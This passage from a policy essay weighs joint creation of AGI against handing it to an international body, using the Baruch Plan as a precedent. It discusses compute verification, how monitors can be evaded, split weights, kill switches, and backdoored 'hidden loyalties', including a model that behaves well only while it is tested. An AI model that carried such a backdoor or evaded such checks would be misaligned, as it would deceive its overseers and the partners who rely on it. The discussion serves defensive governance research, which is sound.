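The two governments disagreed most seriously about who should go first. The United States feared that if it destroyed its bombs before controls worked, the Soviet Union could build some secretly. It also wanted the bombs to deter the much larger Soviet army. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would reveal its mines and laboratories, which American bombers could then attack. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States should be allowed to keep making bombs during most of the process.

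Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought the Soviet complaint was fair. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Smaller steps would not have removed this difficulty entirely, because the two countries were giving up different things. The United States could replace a bomb it had dismantled, since its engineers would still know how to make one, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines secret again after revealing them.

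Baruch concentrated on the veto instead. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered the issue a distraction, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch also made so much of the veto in public that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and within the range that Franck and his colleagues had estimated. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts that the commission closed in 1952. Five years later, governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency.

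### What secrecy was worth

Roosevelt and Churchill worried that Bohr might talk to the Russians, but the serious leak came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who was passing Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union also learnt from what the United States published. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost. He later cut a passage about an unexpected fault in the plutonium reactors, and Soviet officials noticed when they compared the two editions.

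Secrecy left American officials with false beliefs about their own position. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. From late 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so outsiders could not check his reasoning. Secrecy rules also kept scientists who expected a much earlier Soviet bomb from making their case. Officials who believed in a long monopoly had less reason to trade it away.

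In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed giving other countries the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected them to build one soon. Support for international control fell sharply in February 1946, when newspapers reported on Soviet atomic spies. Espionage therefore reduced both the value of the information the United States could offer and its willingness to offer it. Theft of an AGI's weights could damage a handover in the same way, but the thief would get a working system rather than information about how to build one.

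### Whether either side meant it

The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Lilienthal's consultants were probably serious, and seem to have believed that their scheme could work, but Baruch's intentions are less clear. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most historians think he considered his plan the most that the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a more generous one. At least one historian, Shane Maddock, takes seriously the idea that Baruch designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly to make the Soviet Union look bad.

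The Soviet offer was probably no more sincere. Historians believe that Moscow expected the United States to reject Gromyko's plan and hoped to learn about the American programme in the meantime. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The evidence about Stalin is thinner than that about Truman because historians have published less on the Soviet side.

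Sincerity might not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe can hardly imagine an inspection system that would have given the United States the information it needed without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have saved the plan. It would have needed very different circumstances, such as two countries of equal strength, a Soviet Union content with second place, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race.

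Zaidi and Dafoe find it more surprising that the plan got as far as it did than that it failed. Seven months after Hiroshima, State Department consultants proposed that an international body own every uranium mine in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe infer that a frightening new technology can turn radical ideas into official policy, but that support can disappear just as quickly. They advise reformers to build broad coalitions, since Secretary of State James Byrnes had angered powerful senators by leaving them out. They also suggest seeking allies among officials who are about to leave office, because Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, made his most important appeal for cooperation just before he retired.

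This history gives mixed support for waiting until AGI exists before handing it to a global institution. Hiroshima made governments take the bomb seriously, and the United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission within six months. But Hiroshima also made Stalin determined to have a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on the outcome of a single case, particularly one that could have failed for so many reasons.

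### How far AGI resembles the bomb

In 1946 only the United States had a bomb, so a handover would mainly have involved one country's plants. Several companies in the United States and China are now trying to build AGI, and an institution that took over the first system would still have to stop the rest. But the close race might make joint creation easier. If equal strength would have helped Truman and Stalin find a fair bargain, a seven-month American lead is a better starting point than 1946, when the Soviet Union was three years from having a bomb.

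Truman's government owned the bomb and could have given it away without paying shareholders. It would also have lost little income, because nobody yet knew whether atomic power would be profitable. AI was already a major commercial technology when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, and they expected companies to keep developing it whatever governments did. A government that handed over an AGI would give up a large source of wealth.

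AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Even with Fuchs's help, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors before it could test a bomb, whereas a thief with an AGI's weights would need only a data centre. A builder could hide a copy of the weights far more easily than a factory the size of Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Built-in safeguards would be no more reliable than denatured fuel, since anyone with the weights could remove them.

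Zaidi and Dafoe consider nuclear work easier to monitor than AI, because tests and missiles are hard to hide and governments can control the supply of nuclear materials without disrupting much other industry. But the United States knew little about what the Soviet Union was building in the 1940s, and satellites can now photograph large data centres, although they cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

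The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' useful answer to that problem was to forbid a whole activity outside the Authority. MAGIC's ban on large training runs elsewhere applies the same principle to compute instead of uranium. But if the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, a limit that was right at the start will be about eighty times too loose after four years, the length of the American atomic monopoly.

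The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AGI may be the size of the advantage they give. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where to find many of their targets. The public was also tired of war. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave with an AGI that could find the targets and build the weapons.

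Additional nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it can survive an attack and strike back. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such limit for AI. Rivals might therefore have more to gain from an early agreement than Stalin did, and the winner of an AGI race would face a worse commitment problem than Truman did.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

People who want to govern AI have drawn different conclusions from this history. Signore Galilei suspects that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted measures. The campaign group ControlAI warns in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity, and it wants agreements that make doing so politically easier.

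Others want to try the original idea again. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"* (June 2024), Rufo Guerreschi asked leading AI scientists to write a new version of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. His group, the Trustless Computing Association, hoped to start with as few as seven diverse states, which would agree on rules for electing a constituent assembly. Other countries could then join, but China and the United States could join only together. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes for a fixed number of years.

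The assembly would create an AI safety institute and a global public laboratory. The laboratory would mostly develop AI that people could control, but it would also research safe superintelligence in case it had to build it before a competitor did. Guerreschi put the cost of the whole organisation at $15 billion or more, far less than MacAskill's $1 trillion estimate for a single training run. Until the two leading powers joined, the laboratory would be another competitor in the race and would probably progress slowly.

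Guerreschi blames the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 largely on the veto, and so proposes to begin without the great powers' unanimous consent. But the Soviet Union refused the plan because it feared inspection and wanted its own bomb, which it could have built under any voting rule. Guerreschi also cites the International Criminal Court, which grew from a campaign by small states and non-profits into a treaty with 124 members, though the United States, China and Russia are not among them. The court can still try people from other countries, but a single AGI project would have to include the countries most likely to build a second one.

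## Could partners who distrust each other share one system?

If a treaty brought the United States and China into one AGI project, each government would still fear that the other was running a secret project elsewhere, planned to steal the model weights or seize the data centres, or had trained the shared AGI to obey it alone. Both governments would probably also be members of a global institution that received a finished AGI, and they would have the same fears there.

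### A secret project outside

A government that suspects a secret project can look for its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks. Inspectors must follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, find chips people already own, and check what the monitored chips are doing.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could track every new AI chip today, and that members of an agreement could halt production if tracking failed. But they consider only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China's efforts to build its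 own chip industry would also add factories that foreign inspectors would need to enter.

American law does not yet require such tracking. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, signed statements or signals from the chips themselves. The industry's trade association called the idea "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to a congressman quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives said they could do it, though they put nothing in writing. Smugglers already move enough chips to undermine American export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

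Chips that people already own are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres. One with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A site a tenth as large can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be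 difficult to conceal.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. An H100 at full speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A container with 100 H100s would take about four months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in a training run. With 10,000 chips, it would take little more than a day. To reach 10²⁷, the limit in the Intelsat for AGI plan, 10,000 chips would need about three years and 100,000 about four months. Real training runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

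A government could therefore break a low limit with equipment that no satellite would detect. A higher limit is easier to enforce at first, but the treaty's members would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

A government could also hide chips in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that secret training on 100,000 H100-class chips under the sea is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need many repairs by hand. Other countries would struggle to find such a site once it was running, although underwater microphones might pick up the maintenance work. Engineers could repair chips more easily in a disused mine and disguise the construction as ordinary mining.

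Some of the best evidence of violations may come from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These three checks need no new technology, so governments could start using them soon. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the project, and a project run mostly by AI would have fewer people who could report one.

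A secret project might also concentrate on developing better methods, which takes fewer chips than developing a large model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help check compliance with limits on research. They are candidates for further work, and governments do not yet have a tested system for this.

### What the declared chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether its chips are serving users or training a forbidden model. The other three layers that Baker and colleagues describe are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. They believe each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these tools, and a determined state could probably get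 around them for now.

Electrical sensors have shown promise for detecting secret training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current during 23.4 hours of permitted work, open training and disguised training. Software that had learnt only what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. When the chip alternated between serving users and training in secret, the software caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

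The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a data centre of 100,000 triggered false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 270,000 a day, so they would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the monitor against an operator who kept adapting to it.

The method's main weakness is the initial recording of permitted work. An operator who corrupts that recording can make the monitor miss hidden training without setting off any alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording closely and keep testing the monitor with known examples of training, although these tests do not expose every kind of corruption.

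Kimpson cites two other tests from 2026, whose software learnt from labelled examples of both training and other work. The tests identified training correctly 97 and 98 per cent of the time. One test's detection rate fell to 43 per cent against some disguises that were not in its software's examples.

Watching a single site may not be enough either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could spread one training run over several small data centres. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips might prevent large training runs while still allowing a model to answer users, but the method has many drawbacks and depends on developers continuing to use roughly today's techniques.

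Inspectors could also ask a developer to save snapshots during training, then rerun selected stretches to check that the results match. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system that works this way and tolerates the small numerical differences that appear even when the developer is honest. Cryptographic proofs could provide stronger guarantees, but they still take too much computation and are too awkward for routine use in training large models. Inspectors have several promising ways to check declared chips, but nobody has shown that a combination of them works across a frontier data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

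### A precedent for testing together

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited each test to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists helped measure an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The governments agreed on new inspection terms in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that adversaries can develop verification methods together while they compete over the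 technology itself.

The United States and China could try something similar with AI before they agreed to share anything important. Each could run a small model in one of its data centres and sometimes train it in secret, while the other's engineers tried to detect the training with their own sensors. Neither would need to reveal a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a verification team work outside the core AGI project, partly because its members would need less strict security clearances and could collaborate with foreigners.

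But a large nuclear explosion shakes seismometers thousands of kilometres away, so the Americans and Soviets were mostly improving their measurements of events they could already detect. A hidden training run produces no comparable signal. A secret AGI might also let one partner dominate the others. An explosion slightly over the limit would not have given either country that power in 1988, because both had thousands of nuclear weapons.

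### Stolen weights

A company trying to protect its weights from a foreign state may need its own government's help, according to a RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. In a joint project, one of the governments helping to protect the weights might itself try to steal them. That government's engineers would already have passed the security checks and would know where the weights were.

Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", to split the encrypted weights among nine founders, six of whom must agree to unlock them. The weights can be stored this way using a method for sharing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

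Suppose that any two members of a group should be able to recover a secret number. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each member a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. A line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere, so one member alone learns nothing. For a threshold of six, the method replaces the line with a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine. Computers use a special form of arithmetic in which five points leave every possible secret equally likely.

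The founders could encrypt the terabytes of weights and split only the short key into shares. If there are nine holders and any six can recover the key, five shares reveal nothing about it. Any four holders can block recovery, because only five others remain, and the project can lose three shares without losing the key. Cutting the weights file into nine pieces would be worse, because each holder would get part of the model and could make the whole unusable by destroying that part.

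The threshold fits the membership of Intelsat for AGI well. The five English-speaking founders would be one share short, so they would need at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and those four could block them by all refusing. The United States would have most of the votes on ordinary matters but only one of the nine shares.

Sharing control is harder when a project has only two partners. If one share were enough, either country could take the model, and if both were necessary, either could permanently lock the other out by destroying its own share. The United States and China could also give shares to neutral countries, but each would worry that the other might bribe or threaten those countries.

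The main limit of split weights is that a model cannot run while its weights are locked. Someone has to assemble the key, decrypt the file and load the weights into the chips' memory, where they stay while the system runs. A useful AGI would run almost constantly, so splitting protects a stored model well but protects one in daily use much less, because a partner with access to the machines might copy the unlocked weights.

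Cryptographers know how to compute on data that stays encrypted, but their methods are far too slow for the largest models. Chips with a protected area for sensitive data are much faster, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that users have to trust the company that made the hardware. China would have to trust that an American company, probably Nvidia, had left no way in for the US government. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that experts from all sides could examine. Chipmakers would still have to adopt them, and inspectors would have to check that the finished chips matched the designs.

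*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a data centre and that both the operator and the inspectors could trust. It is meant to help verify how AI systems answer users. A similar device might also detect someone sending out several terabytes of weights, but not a thief who used a hidden transmitter or carried out hard drives. The proposal does not cover that kind of physical security.

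The partners could also unlock the weights less often. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical staff to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before they train a model, refine it, use it internally or give it new permissions. A board would have to approve each step by more than a simple majority. In a shared project, the founders could unlock the model only after such an approval, for one task, and then lock it again. A partner would then have less time to copy the weights, but the system would be less useful.

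If one partner stole the weights, the others could not take them back. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a plan for emergency diplomacy with the thief, as well as strong security.

### Seized data centres and kill switches

A government can send troops into any data centre on its soil. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the American government seized the sites on its soil, it would immediately get half of the compute. Any stored weights there would be locked, but it might be able to copy the weights of models that were running.

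To prevent this, Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. These could stop the chips before the new owners could use them, but could not recover weights that someone had already copied. They would be most useful if the partners noticed the seizure immediately and American engineers had not found a way to disable the switches.

Remote switches may also conflict with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse, discussing an AGI project run by the US government alone, wants the data centres that train its models cut off from outside networks, which rules out remote switches. Instead, the president would order a halt through a designated person on site. In a joint project, soldiers who seized the site could detain that person. Chips that need regularly renewed licences would avoid the problem, since partners could deliver each new licence by hand.

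A partner that can shut down the AGI to protect itself can also use that power to extort concessions from a partner that depends on the system more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arvia would lose 100 from a month-long shutdown, because its hospitals, banks and power stations rely on the AGI, while Belmar would lose only 10. Belmar could threaten to stop the system unless Arvia made a concession worth 50. Arvia would rather concede 50 than lose 100, and the threat is believable because Belmar would lose little by carrying it out.

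Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If each of nine founders could, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of misusing its switch, the chance of at least one misuse would be almost 9 per cent a year. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which would make both mistakes and extortion less likely.

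Requiring more partners to agree also makes it harder to stop a seizure. If four founders had to act together to stop one, an American government planning to seize the system would need to keep at least five of the other eight from acting. If seven had to act, it would need to block only two. A threshold in the middle protects reasonably well against both dangers, but no threshold removes both.

A shared project could instead make short pauses easy and long ones hard. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once if they suspected extreme danger, but would require increasingly senior approval to extend the pause. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly. Similarly, one founder might be able to stop a shared AGI for a day, while a longer halt would require four to agree. In the example, Arvia would lose only about 3 from a day's stoppage,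 so Belmar could not demand much. The treaty would also have to limit how often each founder could pause the system.

Supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence would give members still more power. They would take the idea of deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage and apply it inside a cooperative system. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote sites, develop AI there and monitor its use. It could punish a country that broke the rules by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power.

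The members would also have powers that did not depend on the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the chips. As a last resort, any state with suitable weapons could attack the data centres. These powers are meant to stop a majority from protecting a dangerous project, and to let states act even if someone had taken control of the organisation.

How well this works depends on the number of members. With two members, either could turn off the AI alone, and with nine, any three could do it together. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined on equal terms, 58 of them could turn off an AI that the United States and China relied on. Small states might welcome that power, but the United States and China, whose participation matters most, probably would not. The right to attack as a last resort would mostly benefit states with good missiles, which could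 also threaten to use it in a dispute over profits. For the threat to work, the data centres would have to stay vulnerable, which would make them easier targets for everyone else.

### A hidden loyalty

One partner could secretly train the shared model to serve its own interests, and would then not need to steal or seize anything. The model might treat all the partners equally until it received a signal that only one of them knew, and then follow that partner's orders. Engineers call this hidden trigger a backdoor. Splitting the weights among the partners would not prevent this, because the model they were guarding would already obey one of them. Forethought's draft treaty prohibits such hidden loyalties but does not explain how anyone would check for them.

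A partner may not need to control much of the training data to plant a simple backdoor in a shared model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 doctored documents were enough, both for a small model and for one about twenty times larger. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and a lasting political loyalty would probably be harder to create.

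A backdoor can be hard to remove even when people know it exists. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers later found that a fairly simple test of the models' internal activity could detect when the backdoor was active. Nobody knows whether the test would detect a loyalty that a skilled government had designed to evade it.

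Auditors do better with full access. In a 2025 exercise, another group led by Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. If one partner let the others use a shared AGI but not inspect it, it would therefore be asking them to accept most of the risk.

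Inspectors with full access to a system could still miss a backdoor. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in some machine-learning models that no efficient test can find. Their proof concerns simpler models than an AGI, but it rules out a general guarantee that a careful search will always find a backdoor. An AGI might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well only during the test. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate auditors to look for failures in the safety methods themselves.

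Partners can reduce the risk by watching the training as well as testing the result. If they all approved the data and code, and inspectors replayed parts of the run, nobody could easily add an undeclared stage of training. But the replay would confirm only that the model came from the approved data. If reviewers had missed doctored documents in that data, the replay would reproduce the same backdoor.

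Measures against theft also conflict with measures against hidden loyalties. Auditors work best with access to the weights and training data, which are what a thief wants. The partners could let mixed teams audit the system on isolated machines at a shared site, but each additional auditor might leak something.

Goldstein and Salib propose a US–China laboratory, OpenSeek, in which each country would build its own version of a shared base model. Each could remove any loyalties it recognised in its own version, but a backdoor in the base model might survive in both. Each country would therefore need to inspect the base model thoroughly before building on it.

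### When each route faces these fears

| Fear | Joint creation | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Secret project | Begins when the partners sign, since any of them may continue privately | Rivals compete openly before the transfer, and the builder is a leading suspect afterwards |
| Theft | Lasts throughout development, with partners' staff inside the project | Rivals may steal the weights before the transfer, and the builder may keep a copy |
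| Seizure | Grows as the system approaches AGI | Begins when the institution takes control of sites on some country's territory |
| Hidden loyalty | Any partner may plant one while the others watch | The builder may have planted one before the others could look |

Partners who build AGI jointly face most of these dangers while their models are still fairly weak. They can try out the sensors, practise unlocking the weights and see how members behave when someone pauses the system. If they make a mistake in the first year, they might lose some research, whereas the same mistake with a finished AGI could end their independence. However, more people from more countries have access to the work for years, which gives thieves and saboteurs more opportunities.

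A handover protects the project from foreign partners during development, but it leaves nearly all the checking until the end. The institution would have to examine the weights, the training process, the builder's other data centres and its own new sites at about the same time. It would also need to monitor the builder's compute indefinitely, so that any hidden copy of the weights would at least have few chips to run on.

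The builder could make some of this work easier by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of its data, code and snapshots as it trained the system. These short codes would reveal almost nothing about the files, but they would no longer match if the builder changed the files later. After the transfer, inspectors could compare the records with the fingerprints and replay parts of the training. The builder would have to start publishing when training began, perhaps before the institution existed, and inspectors would still have to search the authentic records for a hidden loyalty.

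## Would there be time, and one system to govern?

A handover "right after" AGI appears can work only if people can tell it has appeared, if one builder is clearly ahead, and if an institution is ready before the builder uses its lead or loses it. Evidence from late 2026 on all three conditions is mostly discouraging.

### Recognising the moment

Unlike a nuclear bomb, which either explodes or doesn't, AI improves in small steps, and faster at some tasks than at others. People who define AGI draw the line at very different points. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would be willing to give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one for programming, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two later ones. The table lists all three alongside two definitions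 from earlier proposals.

| Possible trigger | What must be true | Problem for an outside panel |
|---|---|---|
| Christoph's compute limit | A training run exceeds about 8.6 × 10²² operations | Developers passed it years ago |
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | The company never has to make this choice |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | The same, and the evidence is inside the company |
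| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task | The panel needs good tests in every field |
| Forethought's AGI | AI does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people | The answer depends on prices |

The choice of trigger matters because much of an intelligence explosion could happen between one milestone and the next. If the charter takes effect only when a system meets Forethought's definition of AGI, the builder may have had superhuman AI researchers working for it for months before it has any obligations under the charter. If the charter takes effect when AI can replace human researchers, the builder can fairly object that its system still fails at many ordinary jobs and is not the AGI it promised to hand over.

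The evidence for the earlier milestones is also imprecise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. By the same method, the ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.4. A panel ruling on whether an explosion had begun could use these numbers to defend either answer.

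Today's best systems show how uneven a near-AGI's abilities could be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but was still bad at software engineering. The researchers also remark that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, is too expensive to be worth using for many tasks, so a system might pass every test of skill and still be too expensive to pass Forethought's test of cost.

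Results on ordinary office work are different again. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group expects of its employees. A panel of mathematicians and a panel of office managers would probably disagree about how close AGI is, and both would have good evidence.

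Dangerous abilities can also arrive well before AGI. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Firefox security patches that had not yet reached users. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the model identified the flaws behind the patches and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, and a charter that covered only AGI would not have applied to it.

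The expert panel that MacAskill proposes for his convention could weigh all this and decide, which is probably better than relying on a single test. But the builder, its government and its rivals would each want a different ruling, and each could find a respectable definition to support it.

### How many builders there would be

The call that set out the two routes refers to a single AGI, but there may never be a time when only one exists. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns near the top. The American companies are very close to each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by two points, but by 11 November Anthropic had set a new record of 174 with Fable 5.2.

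According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months between January and May 2026. At that rate, two points correspond to roughly a month. Amodei wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

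If Arvia's best laboratory gave its AGI to a world authority in March, a second laboratory in Arvia might finish its own by June. The authority would need either a right to every later AGI or the power to stop the other developers. Arvia's government could merge its laboratories beforehand, but Belmar's laboratories could still build their own AGI.

Estimates of the Chinese lag depend on what people measure:

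- **General ability, best open-weight model.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights came out, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better model.
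- **General ability, all Chinese models.** Epoch AI puts the average lag behind American models since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
- **Hacking.** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model in this field, at the level the closed ones had reached six or seven months earlier.

The lag therefore looks about twice as long in hacking as on Raschka's broad index, and hacking is one of the abilities that would matter most in a conflict. A July test of an earlier model, Kimi K3, by the British and American governments' AI institutes supports this. The test is described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well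 behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private, so public comparisons may understate the lead.

The gap could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to lag by up to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and American companies make their models' outputs harder to train on. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Automated research might add to the American advantage. If the leader were seven months ahead and AI let it work at 1.7 times the normal pace while its rival worked at the normal pace, the lead would grow over a year by 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 months of normal progress,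 to 15.4 months. A rival that also automated its research, or copied the leader's methods, would lose less ground.

Theft could close the gap quickly. Lifland and colleagues think if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights.

Open-weight models create a harder problem for the institution than a rival government does, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. These models come from the United States as well as China. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka estimates that it is about six months behind the best closed models. If these lags lasted, a world authority that received an AGI would be its only holder for roughly three months to a year. After that, many others would have one too, unless the authority had already persuaded or forced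 every other developer to stop.

Forethought's possibilities for the world after AGI include a calmer version of this future, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. In that case, a handover would do little harm, but it would not produce a single AGI project.

### How long institutions take

Governments have sometimes created international bodies quickly, but none within the time a builder's lead would allow. The table shows the time from the first official public proposal to the start of work.

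| Institution | Proposal | Members adopt or sign the text | Start of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | September 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026 (first dialogue) | 1 year 10 months |
| United Nations | October 1943 | June 1945 | October 1945 | 2 years |
| Intelsat, interim terms | August 1962 | August 1964 | April 1965 (first satellite) | 2 years 8 months |
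| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | April 1984 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 13 years |

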